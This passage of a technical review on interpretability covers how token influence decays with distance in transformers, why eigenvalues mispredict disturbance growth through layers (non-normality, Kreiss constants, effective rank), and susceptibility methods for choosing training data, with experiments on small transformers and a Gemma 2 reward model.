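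The words themselves matter too. Maiorca and colleagues compared how much attention different models give each token of a text, after removing the average effect of position. Among the Pythia models and others that use the same tokens, average agreement was 0.83 on real text (1 is perfect), 0.72 on shuffled words and 0.60 on random tokens. Some of what determines a token's importance therefore survives shuffling, even with the average effect of position removed.

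### A falling profile and a U-shaped one

Chowdhury found that in the trained Qwen2-0.5B, influence on the last token is high at both ends of the prompt. A curve that keeps falling with distance doesn't necessarily contradict this, even though the start of the prompt is furthest from the last token, because the two curves average over different pairs of tokens.

Suppose that in a text of 1,024 tokens, influence is exactly (r + 1)^(−0.8) for every pair of tokens r apart, except that the first token always has an influence of 0.5. Influence on the last token then falls from 1 at the last token itself to 0.007 in the middle of the text and 0.004 at the second token, before jumping to 0.5 at the first.

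Of the 524 pairs of tokens in the text that are 500 positions apart, only one includes the first token, and the median influence at that distance is still 0.007. At distance 1,000 there are 24 pairs, and the one that includes the first token raises the mean from 0.004 to 0.025 but leaves the median almost unchanged. The median influence therefore keeps falling with distance, although every prediction in the text depends heavily on the first token.

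A wider region of strong influence at the start of the text would show up in the median, but only at long distances. If the first 10% of tokens had extra influence, they would account for more than half of the pairs only at distances above 80% of the text's length. A profile that stopped at a shorter distance would show only decay.

Normalisation can also change the shape of the decay. Suppose a model responds equally to every available token, and we scale the influences on each prediction so that they add up to 1. Each token then has an influence of 0.1 on the prediction at position 10, but only 0.001 on the prediction at position 1,000. In a 1,000-token text, the average influence falls sevenfold, from 0.0075 at distance 0 to 0.0011 at distance 900, even though the model's response doesn't depend on distance. This happens because only late predictions have tokens that far back, and the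 scaling makes the influence of each token on those predictions small.

Maiorca and colleagues scale the influences on each prediction to add up to 1, so some of the decay they report may come from the scaling. *How Token Influence Decays with Distance* avoids this problem by dividing by the sensitivity at distance zero, so an equal response at every distance gives a value of 1 throughout.

### From average profiles to single prompts

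An average profile can have a shape that no single prompt has. Suppose exactly one earlier token matters for each prediction, and the chance that it lies r positions back is proportional to 1/r. Averaged over many predictions, influence falls smoothly as 1/r, but no single prediction shows a gradual decay. The median influence would be zero at every distance, because the token at any given distance doesn't matter for most predictions.

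In real models, distant text sometimes affects a prediction much more than it does on average. When Sheriff replaced all visible text more than 64 tokens from the hidden token, at least 72% of the probability moved to different tokens in the most affected 5% of cases. These cases would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to ignore distant text.

Finding the influential tokens in one prompt requires the derivatives for that prompt. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, calculate the influence of token t as

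‖vᵀJ_t‖

where J_t is the Jacobian from the token's initial vector to the model's final vector, and v is a chosen direction in the space of final vectors. This is the length of a sensitivity vector, so one backward pass gives it for every token in the prompt. There are three choices of v:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the direction that determines the logit of a chosen word, and finds the tokens that affect that word.
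- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change alters the whole set of next-token probabilities most.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of the final vector itself. Lengthening this vector increases all differences between logits, so this scope finds the tokens that affect the model's confidence. (Normalisation does not fix the length completely, because the model rescales the vector's entries afterwards.)

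When a small Llama 3.2 model completed a description of a person, Semantic Scope traced "liberal" to "Columbia" in the prompt and "conservative" to "the South". Fisher Scope traced "world" to the Italian word "mondo" when a larger version translated Dante's *Inferno*. In a phrase without a word-for-word translation, it traced each English word to several Italian ones.

Two examples with numbers show how much the profile can depend on the prompt, even when the model's weights are the same. The researchers gave the model a series of two-digit numbers and asked it to continue. When the numbers came from the Lorenz system, a set of equations whose solutions return to similar patterns but never repeat exactly, earlier stretches that resembled the latest one had the most influence. When the numbers came from a random walk, recent numbers had the most influence.

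To test the scopes more systematically, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues replaced the vectors of the most influential 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the probability of the correct next word fell. They tested six models from three families on passages whose last word depends on distant context and on translations from German. In nearly every case, removing the tokens ranked highest by the best scope lowered the probability at least as much as removing those chosen by older gradient methods. First-order influence was evidently good enough to rank tokens even for a change as large as zeroing a vector, but the test doesn't show whether it predicts the size of each effect.

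Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope matched or outperformed methods that used the correct word. This is useful when there is no single correct next word, as in most translation. The derivatives are the same kind researchers have used since the first saliency maps for image classifiers.

These examples matter for the multigrid analogy because a coarse level requires neighbouring points to have similar effects, as well as influence that decays slowly. On the string, pushes 400 and 410 points away have nearly the same effect, so one coarse point can represent both. In text, one of two neighbouring tokens may be the name on which the prediction depends and the other a comma. A summary of every hundred tokens could easily lose the name, however slowly average influence decays.

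The alternative is to keep individual tokens. Maiorca and colleagues found that largely the same tokens in a document are influential in different models, even after removing the effect of position. Across 16 models, the average correlation between one model's ranking and the consensus of the others was 0.77 when both came from the same document and 0.03 when they came from different documents. They used attention statistics, which partly track these influences, to decide which tokens' stored vectors a model should keep when memory is short. On standard tests, this performed about as well as methods that need extra training or recalculate for each document how much each attention head should keep.

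## Why eigenvalues mispredict propagation through depth

Under the 0.8 rule, a single number determines how long a disturbance lasts. A layer that acts on thousands of numbers has eigenvalues instead. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which the layer's matrix stretches or shrinks an eigenvector, a direction that the matrix does not turn. If every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in magnitude, applying the layer repeatedly eventually removes any disturbance, but this can take more than the few dozen layers in a language model.

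### A disturbance that grows before it decays

The matrix A with rows (0.8, 5) and (0, 0.6) has eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.6, which suggests that a disturbance loses at least a fifth of its size at every step. But if we start with (0, 1) and apply A repeatedly, the first entry rises to 5, 7 and 7.4 before it begins to fall. It is still above 1 after 14 steps, and falls to 0.29 after 20.

The disturbance grows because the eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (−25, 1), point in almost opposite directions. The disturbance (0, 1) is 25 times the first plus the second, so it is the sum of two large vectors, (25, 0) and (−25, 1), that nearly cancel. One step shrinks these by different amounts, to (20, 0) and (−15, 0.6), which add up to (5, 0.6).

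A normal matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors, so components along them cannot cancel. If its eigenvalues are all below 1 in magnitude, every disturbance shrinks from the first step. Symmetric matrices and rotations are normal, but matrices that pass disturbances in only one direction, as the causal mask requires, usually are not. For example, the two-token layer from the first section, with rows (1, 0) and (0.3, 1), has both eigenvalues equal to 1, yet token 2's response to token 1 grows by 0.3 with every layer.

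The same problem arose earlier in the study of turbulence. *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* (Trefethen et al., 1993) discusses fluid flowing between two fixed plates. The eigenvalues predict that smooth flow becomes unstable at a Reynolds number of 5,772 (the number rises with speed and falls with viscosity), but in laboratories turbulence appears at about 1,000. If one plate slides past the other instead, the eigenvalues predict smooth flow at any speed, but turbulence appears at a Reynolds number of about 350. Physicists traditionally blamed the linear approximation for these errors, but Trefethen and colleagues blamed the use of eigenvalues, because the linear equations can amplify small disturbances by factors of around 100,000 even though every eigenvector decays.

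Temporary growth also narrows the range of disturbance sizes for which linear response holds. Trefethen and colleagues study a two-variable system whose linear part amplifies a disturbance at most 6.28 times before it decays. They add a nonlinear term that only rotates the state and supplies no energy. With this term, any starting disturbance above about 0.0004 in the direction they tested grows to a size of about 1, because the rotation keeps turning it back towards the direction that grows. Similarly, a patch that is small where an experimenter applies it may no longer be small a few layers later.

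### The resolvent, the pseudospectrum and the Kreiss constant

A single kick reveals the Green's function, and a sustained push reveals the resolvent. Suppose we add the same push s at every step, so that x(k+1) = A x(k) + s. The state settles where x = Ax + s, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹ s. If the push instead changes by a factor z per step, the response is

(zI − A)⁻¹ s

multiplied by the same growing, shrinking or oscillating factor. The matrix (zI − A)⁻¹ is the resolvent.

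For the 0.8 rule, the resolvent is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so a constant push of 1 builds up to 5. For the matrix A above, the resolvent at z = 1 has rows (5, 62.5) and (0, 2.5), so a constant push of 1 on the second number builds up to 62.5 in the first. A normal matrix with the same eigenvalues could build up at most 5.

The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The ε-pseudospectrum is the set of all z for which the resolvent's norm is at least 1/ε. *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix* (Mitchell, 2019) also gives an equivalent definition, the set of all eigenvalues that A can have after a change of norm at most ε. In the example, replacing the 0 in the lower left corner of A with 0.016 raises the larger eigenvalue from 0.8 to 1. For a normal matrix with the same eigenvalues, this takes a change of norm 0.2.

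The Kreiss constant condenses all this into one number:

K(A) = the largest value of (|z| − 1) ‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖ for |z| above 1

In the geometric reading given by *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026), K measures how far beyond 1 a change to the matrix can push an eigenvalue, relative to the size of the change. For A, the best ratio comes from a change of size 0.067, which can move an eigenvalue to 1.29, so K is about 4.3. The Kreiss matrix theorem then limits the growth:

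K(A) ≤ the largest ‖Aᵏ‖ over all k ≤ e n K(A)

where n is the number of rows and e is 2.718. For A the limits are 4.3 and 24, and the actual maximum is 7.4. A stable normal matrix has K = 1. With 4,096 rows, the upper limit is about 11,000 times the lower one, so in a language model only the lower limit is of much use.

The theorem concerns one matrix applied repeatedly, but a transformer has a different matrix at each layer. Eigenvalues can then completely fail to predict growth. The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) both have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice removes any disturbance. But alternating them can multiply a disturbance by 4 every two steps. A single layer's Kreiss constant describes a hypothetical network that repeats that layer, and only experiments can show whether it is informative about the real network.

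### A test with criteria fixed in advance

A July 2026 study with pre-registered success criteria ran such an experiment on attention, comparing eigenvalues with resolvent quantities in GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B.

The raw Kreiss constant is useless here because the causal mask determines it. Every token's attention weights add up to 1, and the first token can attend only to itself. If we raise the first token's value by 1, repeated attention can therefore raise all n tokens by 1, which turns a change of length 1 into a change of length √n. Weighted averages cannot produce more growth than this, so the constant is √n for every causal attention matrix, trained or random. For a text of 128 tokens, it is 11.3.

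The mask's contribution can be subtracted exactly. Let P be the matrix that copies the first token's value to every position. Multiplying P by any causal attention matrix, in either order, gives P again, so for two layers

(A₂ − P)(A₁ − P) = A₂A₁ − P

The remaining part describes how far each token's value deviates from the first token's, and these deviations still multiply from layer to layer.

Suppose a head gives each token a weight of 0.1 on itself and 0.9 on the previous token. Its matrix has zeros above the diagonal, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, and after subtracting P the largest is 0.1. Over twelve such layers, the eigenvalues predict that a deviation shrinks to 10⁻¹². But most of a deviation of 1 at token 2 survives and moves 10 to 12 tokens further on, with a largest value of 0.38 at any one token. The eigenvalues depend only on how much each token attends to itself,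 so they don't capture what attention passes from one token to another.

Similarly, when the study multiplied trained models' attention matrices through all the layers, the eigenvalue estimates of the surviving deviation were wrong by 7 to 11 orders of magnitude. The error did not appear in matched controls with randomised attention. One control shuffled the weights within each row, which keeps attention equally concentrated but changes where it goes. The error therefore comes from the attention pattern that training produces.

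These products differ greatly from a transformer's Green's function because they average the heads in each layer and leave out the value matrices, feed-forward layers and skip connections. Including skip connections reduces the error to a factor of about 300. In the toy example, averaging each attention matrix with the identity raises the weight on the token itself to 0.55. The eigenvalues then predict 0.0008 after twelve layers, while the largest actual value is 0.22, an error of roughly the same size. A factor of 300 is still a large error, but it is a fairer measure of how inaccurate eigenvalues would be for a real model.

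### Sinks that damp disturbances

The study also found that, for most heads, the Kreiss constant of the head's deviations was lower than those of its shuffled versions. These heads are mostly attention sinks, which put much of their weight on the first token regardless of the text. If every token copies the same value from the first one, the differences between tokens disappear at once, and so does any disturbance to a later token. One GPT-2 head that was idle on ordinary text had a constant of 1.0, compared with 8.6 for its shuffled versions.

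A minority of heads, mostly those that copy information from the previous token, had higher constants than their shuffled versions. The excess can be small. For one such head in GPT-2, the constant was 9.6, compared with 9.1 for the shuffled version. The excess doubled when induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence, became active.

These heads are amplifiers only in a weak sense. In most of them, the deviation is largest after a single application and then shrinks. It keeps growing under repetition in only two heads, both in GPT-2, to almost 16 times its original size. These two heads pick up the difference between the first two tokens and spread it over all later ones. Their peaks come after 19 and 64 repetitions, so GPT-2's 12 layers are too few to reach either one.

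An experiment on Llama-3-8B traced the damping to three of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. These three reach thousands of times the typical size, and holding them at zero or at their median value cut average attention to the first token from 0.675 to 0.049 and raised the deviation constant from 1.4 to 7.4. Doing the same to three randomly chosen numbers changed almost nothing. In GPT-2 and Pythia, clamping the largest numbers left the sinks in place, so this mechanism is not universal. The intervention also made all three models' predictions much worse. Llama's prediction loss rose from 3.2 to 14.1, which is worse than treating every token in its vocabulary as equally likely. The experiment, which used only eight texts, therefore shows what sustains the sinks in Llama but can't show whether the damping is useful.

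In checkpoints of Pythia-410m, the damping was absent after 1.1 billion training tokens and reached half its final strength at 8.4 billion, well after the model had formed its induction heads. The attention pattern appeared before or together with the damping in 202 of 213 damped sink heads, above the preset threshold of 90%. In the smaller Pythia-160m, this was true of only 15 of 19 heads, below the threshold.

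### What the resolvent could predict

The main test compared two sets of measurements. The first contained eigenvalues and familiar quantities such as matrix norms and the entropy of the attention weights. The second, the resolvent set, contained Kreiss constants, pseudospectra and other measures of non-normality. A regression used each set, and then both together, to predict properties of held-out attention heads. The resolvent set passed if it predicted these properties better than the first set did, or if adding it to the first set improved the predictions.

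| Property to predict | GPT-2 | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a deviation persists halfway through the layers | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Size of the temporary growth | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Growth that continues after the first step | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Which heads copy from the previous token | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Which heads are induction heads | Failed | Failed | Failed |
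| Which heads matter causally | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The study reports the third row as a negative result overall, because the Kreiss constant and the growth it was supposed to predict are nearly the same thing. The first row is the best result, but the margin is modest. In Llama, the only model where the resolvent set won outright, it explained 45% of the variation against 42% under one scaling of the measurements, and 46% against 31% under the other.

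The last row matters most for understanding a model. No measurement of a single head's matrix, from either set, predicted which heads would change the model's output most when removed. The measurements explained almost none of the variation and ranked the heads no better than chance. A head's importance seems to depend on what the rest of the network does with its output. Ordinary sensitivities capture this effect to first order and ablation measures it directly, so the more elaborate mathematics does not replace either method for this purpose.

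Eigenvalues can still be useful where non-normality is mild. In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map from each layer's states to the next in untrained transformers and calculated the share of its eigenvalues with magnitudes close to 1. This share predicted almost perfectly which training runs would diverge (AUROC 0.995, where 0.5 is chance). In networks without normalisation trained at high learning rates, penalising such eigenvalues cut the divergence rate from 66.7% to 12.5%. Their explanation assumes that the maps are close to normal, which is more plausible before training than after. They warn that temporary growth can break the link between eigenvalues and stability.

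### The Jacobians of whole layers

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) measures what each layer does to a token's vector, which attention matrices leave out because they only describe how tokens mix. The paper calculates the Jacobian of each complete layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B for the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. It excludes mixing by running each token's vector through the layer alone, with no other tokens to attend to. Most of the analysis uses averages over the 1,000 Jacobians.

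One measure, self-alignment, compares the 64 directions to which a layer responds most strongly with the 64 into which it writes most strongly. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 if the two sets are unrelated. In Llama, it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. Another measure, the Henrici departure, gives the part of a matrix that its eigenvalues do not account for. It falls from 83% to 22% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. OLMo and Gemma show the same trend.

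Fernando and Guitchounts describe it as a change from rotation-like early layers to nearly symmetric late ones. A pure rotation is a normal matrix and never amplifies anything, so the Henrici departure is better evidence than the rotation-like structure that disturbances can grow temporarily in the early layers. They also emphasise that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, each corresponding to rotation in a plane, but about 99% do in a random matrix of this size, so the figure is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

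The symmetry of the late layers comes from the skip connection. With it subtracted, self-alignment in Llama stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. The layers' own computations remain non-normal throughout, but they shrink relative to the skip connection. In OLMo before training, the average self-alignment was already 0.95 in the middle layers and 0.98 in the late ones. Training lowered these figures to 0.65 and 0.86. The network therefore starts out nearly symmetric, which may partly explain why eigenvalues work well for Kim and colleagues.

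### A funnel through depth

Multiplying the layers' Jacobians gives the Green's function from the first layer to the last, here with averages in place of the Jacobians for one prompt. To find out how many directions carry most of its action, Fernando and Guitchounts calculated the effective rank

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the square of the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the squares. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions.) If two singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 2. If they are 3 and 1, it is 1.4. Applying the same stretch twice turns them into 9 and 1, and the effective rank falls to 1.07.

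In Llama, the last layer alone has an effective rank of about 436, while all 32 layers together have an effective rank of 6.7. Gemma's 42 layers together have an effective rank of 5.9.

Depth causes some of this fall, even without training. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine et al., 2026) proves that in products of random matrices with some units switched off, as in a ReLU network, each leading singular value grows or shrinks at its own exponential rate, so the ratios between them increase with every layer. For the simplest case, a product of 32 independent 4,096 × 4,096 Gaussian matrices, random-matrix theory gives an effective rank of about 190. This case has no skip connections, which would slow the fall.

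The untrained OLMo is a better control because it has the same architecture as the trained model. Training reduced the effective rank through all layers from about 326 to about 42, a factor of about eight. Fernando and Guitchounts call the drop two orders of magnitude, but that fits only a comparison with a single untrained layer, whose effective rank is about 4,006. The drop through all layers could be larger than eightfold, because they kept at most 512 directions while multiplying, which limits the untrained figure. Their appendix also gives 55.5 for the trained model, from a separate calculation, which would still be a considerable reduction.

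They then tested whether non-normality causes the narrowing. By choosing suitable axes, we can write any matrix with its eigenvalues on the diagonal and zeros below it. This is the Schur form, and for a normal matrix the entries above the diagonal are zero too. The first example in this section is already in this form, with the 5 as its non-normal part. Replacing the 5 with 0 leaves the eigenvalues at 0.8 and 0.6, and raises the effective rank from 1.0 to 1.9. Fernando and Guitchounts did the same to every layer of the three models, and also tried doubling the non-normal part:

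| Effective rank through all layers | Non-normal part removed | As trained | Non-normal part doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The same changes made little difference to the untrained OLMo. Replacing Llama's non-normal part with random numbers of the same overall size raised the effective rank to 216, so the arrangement of the entries matters, not just their overall size. In a further control, giving each layer randomly chosen axes raised Llama's effective rank only to 16.5 but raised OLMo's to 305, close to its value with no non-normal part. So in OLMo, the funnel depends on how the axes of different layers fit together.

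This is good evidence that eigenvalues alone do not produce the funnel. They do contribute, since 45 directions out of 4,096 is still narrow.

### Seven directions and many features

Interpretability researchers often describe a model's knowledge in terms of features, which are directions in the residual stream that stand for concepts. Many think a model stores far more features than the stream has dimensions, with only a few active at a time. Fernando and Guitchounts write that about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end, and that this bottleneck limits how many independent features one forward pass can carry from input to output. If they are right, most features must be lost on the way.

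But a network can have a low effective rank without losing any directions. Suppose it amplifies one direction 100 times and passes 99 others at their original strength. Its effective rank is 1.1. Effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values, so strongly amplifying a few directions lowers it just as suppressing the rest does. To count the directions that survive, we need to compare the singular values themselves with a fixed threshold.

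Saturation, which makes gradients miss some important attention weights, can also hide features. Suppose a unit computes tanh of its input, and a feature switches that input between −3 and 3. The output changes by 1.99, but the slope at either end is only 0.0099, so linear response predicts a change of 0.06. A network that stores a feature reliably might well work this way, because small errors in the unit's input would then hardly affect its output. Such a feature would contribute almost nothing to the Jacobian at any particular input.

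The calculation follows each token in isolation, so it also omits each token's effect on later tokens through attention. In "The capital of Spain is", the vector at "Spain" may determine the answer even if it has little effect on the final vector at its own position, but the effective rank does not measure this influence on the answer.

Averaging the Jacobians over prompts can hide effects from the Jacobian lens, and it can also make the rank too low or too high. If one prompt preserves two directions and another preserves the first but reverses the second, each Jacobian has rank 2 but their average has rank 1. If one prompt preserves only the first direction and another only the second, each Jacobian has rank 1 but their average has rank 2. The effective rank for a single prompt in Llama could therefore be above or below 6.7.

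Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by an averaged Jacobian can account for any share of the variation in a model's internal states. In Claude, the states that the Jacobian lens identifies account for at most 10% of this variation. How strongly the output responds to a direction does not determine how much the model's states vary along it, so a count of features based on one need not match a count based on the other.

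A model can therefore have many features even if it strongly amplifies only a few directions. The low-order surrogate for GPT-2 large is consistent with this, because its 32 directions had to reproduce the response to only one chosen concept at a time. A direct test would find directions outside the span of the leading singular vectors of a single prompt's Jacobian, swap in full-size differences from other prompts along those directions, and measure whether the model's answers change.

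## Responses to changes in the training data

So far, every disturbance to a trained language model has been a change inside a network with fixed weights. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead disturbed the training data, asking how a part of the network would respond to slightly more computer code, for example, or more legal text. The response is a change in an average over many weight settings close to the trained ones.

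### A distribution over nearby weights

Let w* be the trained weights and L(w) the average loss on the training data when the weights are w. Baker and colleagues give each setting w a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term makes settings with a high loss unlikely, and the second keeps w near w*. The values for the small model were nβ = 30 and γ = 300. Physicists use the same form for a system at a fixed temperature, where the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. Here the loss replaces the energy and nβ replaces the inverse temperature.

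The quantity that responds is called the observable, φ. For an attention head, Baker and colleagues hold all other weights at their trained values, vary only the head's own weights, and take φ to be the resulting rise in loss, L(w) − L(w*). They then replace a share h of the training data with other data, such as code from GitHub. If L′ is the loss on the code, the loss on the mixture is L + hΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L. The susceptibility is the first-order change in the average of φ, divided by nβ:

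χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0

The name comes from magnetism, where the susceptibility of a material is the magnetisation it gains per unit of magnetic field.

### Why the response is a covariance

Changing the data multiplies the probability of each setting w by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), which for small h is about 1 − nβhΔL(w). The probabilities must still add up to 1, so we divide by the new total:

⟨φ⟩ with the new data ≈ (⟨φ⟩ − nβh⟨φΔL⟩) / (1 − nβh⟨ΔL⟩) ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

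The last bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL under the original distribution, so

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

For example, a model might have one weight, w, with a loss of w²/2 on the original data and (w − 1)²/2 on the new data. With nβ = 10 and γ = 0, the weight fluctuates around 0 with a variance of 0.1. Here ΔL = 1/2 − w, so if the observable is w, χ is 0.1. Multiplying χ by nβ gives 1, so the predicted average weight rises by h. This prediction, computed from the fluctuations on the original data, is correct because the loss on the mixture is lowest at w = h.

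This is a form of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. It involves no time, so the response equals the covariance, up to a sign, rather than its time derivative. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, call it the static fluctuation–response relation. Unlike the internal states of a model processing a prompt, the weights obey this relation, because Baker and colleagues chose a distribution with the equilibrium form. Only experiments can show whether real training responds to new data as this distribution does.

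The relation makes it possible to measure susceptibilities without retraining. Baker and colleagues draw weight settings with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with random noise and a pull back towards w* added at every step. At each draw they record the loss on the original data and on the new data, then calculate the covariance across draws. The loss on a dataset is an average over its tokens, so a dataset's susceptibility is the average of its tokens' susceptibilities. One set of draws therefore gives the response to any small change in the data, although each head needs its own set.

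Layer depth and token position are not coordinates in this theory. A head's layer is only part of its label, and a token's context matters only because it affects the loss on that token. The theory doesn't describe anything traveling from one site to another, so these responses can't show how a signal gets from "Spain" to the end of a prompt.

### The response matrix of a small transformer

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a 3-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. They took 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and built a response matrix for each layer, with a row for each token and a column for each head.

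Once each head's average is subtracted, a negative entry means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less likely, so the head probably helps predict it. A positive entry suggests that the head suppresses the token.

The strongest pattern in the matrix was almost the same for every head and explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It separated word beginnings and spaces from word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences. Baker and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to divide text into words. However, this uniform pattern may come partly from the definition of φ, which fixes all the weights outside the head. As a result, ⟨φ⟩ also depends on how probable those fixed values are, which changes with new data. This adds nearly the same pattern to every head, apart from a scale factor that standardising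 the columns removes.

The second pattern is better evidence that the method finds real structure. It separated the five heads of the model's known induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, from the other eleven heads. The same split appeared in all four copies of the model trained from different starting weights. But this pattern explained only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. A third, weaker pattern picked out five heads, three of which earlier experiments had linked to closing brackets.

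The susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the change in loss when a head was removed. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the susceptibilities contain new information. It also means that they cannot replace ablation for finding which heads a prediction depends on.

### Clusters of tokens

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured the responses of Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, to 780,000 tokens in context. Each token has a list of susceptibilities, one per head. After removing the pattern common to all tokens, they found 510 clusters of tokens with similar lists.

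The clusters often follow a token's function. An asterisk that means multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that marks italics, while different variable names after a multiplication sign fall in the same one. To explain this, Gordon and colleagues split the statistics of text into patterns, which they compare to the modes in which a molecule can vibrate. A token's susceptibility is then a sum of the model's responses to each pattern, weighted by how strongly the pattern applies to that token. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. Testing this directly would require the true probabilities of every continuation of every context, which are unknown.

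Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting a model's internal states into interpretable directions. About half the clusters (259 of 510) matched a feature in the larger Pythia-70M. The clusters stayed fairly well separated in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Repeating the search in larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters, although larger models presumably respond to more patterns. They suggest this is because sampling is harder with more weights and distances between long lists of susceptibilities are noisier.

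In these experiments, researchers had to judge whether the structure they found was real. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, avoided this problem by studying simple machines whose workings are known exactly. Each machine reads a string one symbol at a time, then accepts or rejects it. They proved that if accepted and rejected strings pass through separate intermediate states, two blocks of the response matrix have rank at most 2. They also proved that a symmetry of the machine produces a matching symmetry of the matrix. Among the 38,019 machines they generated for one task, the low-rank blocks appeared only in those that keep accepted and rejected strings in separate states. Researchers can therefore use the matrix to distinguish between machines that give the same answers in different ways.

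### Choosing data to produce a change

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the matrix in reverse. If μ lists the averages of several observables, a small change dh in the data changes it by

dμ = χ dh

up to the factor nβ. They choose the change they want in μ and solve for the smallest dh that produces it. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez proposed the same kind of calculation for patches but did not test it, whereas Wang and Murfet retrained models on the data they had chosen.

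They first targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They multiplied the training loss on the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models for each setting. Induction heads almost never formed with a weight of 0. With a weight of 4, they formed earlier and were stronger, and the models often had three of them, compared with one or two in the normal models. Responses to other patterns, such as numbers and word endings, also changed somewhat when the weight was 0.

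These effects are in the expected direction, since training that does not reward a model for continuing repeated sequences does little to teach it how. The comparison also omitted weights chosen by a simple rule, such as ignoring every repeated pair of tokens.

In the other experiment in *Patterning*, small transformers were trained to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training examples were chosen so that a model could get them all right either by checking the nesting or by counting opening and closing brackets. On strings such as ")(", which have equal counts but are wrongly nested, a model that checks nesting scores close to 1 and one that counts scores close to 0.

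To favour one rule, Wang and Murfet targeted the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights around a solution. For a loss of (u + v)², for instance, opposite changes to u and v cancel, so the data constrain only one of two directions and λ is 1/2. If they constrained both, λ would be 1. Between two solutions with equal loss, Bayesian learning from n examples favours the one with the lower λ, by a factor of roughly n for each unit of difference. Wang and Murfet measured how each training string affects λ for each rule, made more strings of the most informative kinds, and trained 100 new models on each dataset:

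| Strings added to the training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on λ | Mean score on the revealing strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.310 |
| Correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets | Raise λ for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Nearly equal counts, mostly with closing brackets ahead | Raise λ for counting | Fell for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

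Both datasets moved the models towards the intended rule, and with the first, all 100 learned to count. But the second dataset worked by a different mechanism than predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for linear response. The argument also depends on ordinary training favouring the same solutions as Bayesian learning, which they describe as a hypothesis with some support.

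### A test on reward models

Wang and colleagues tried the method on a much larger model, a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters that they trained to score answers. Such reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and they tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. The observables were losses on three parts of a benchmark. In the Easy part the better answer is longer or more formatted, in the Normal part the styles match, and in the Hard part the worse answer is longer or more formatted. (Observables don't have to belong to a component. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) also uses the loss on a dataset.)

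They set a target of higher loss on Easy and lower loss on Normal and Hard, calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, and retrained the model. Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% and the overall score hardly changed. This roughly matched the target. Weights based on length alone did far worse. However, they used the same benchmark to set the target and to measure the result. On a second benchmark, which they had also consulted when choosing the target, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points.

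As a severe side effect, accuracy fell by 44 points on Easy safety questions where the model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, many of which had received low weights. Resetting those weights to 1 reduced the fall to 13 points. In another run, they used fifteen observables, one for each combination of subject and difficulty, and the fall was only 1.7 points. However, the Hard score then rose by 10.2 points instead of 14.2, and the score on the second benchmark fell by more, 4.3 points. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of observables, because the method protects only the performance they measure.

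The weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also raised the Hard scores of other models, by 16.0 points for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and 13.6 for one with 27 billion, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Transferring patches from a small model to a larger one would require matching their internal sites, but these weights need no such matching because the models share the same training pairs.

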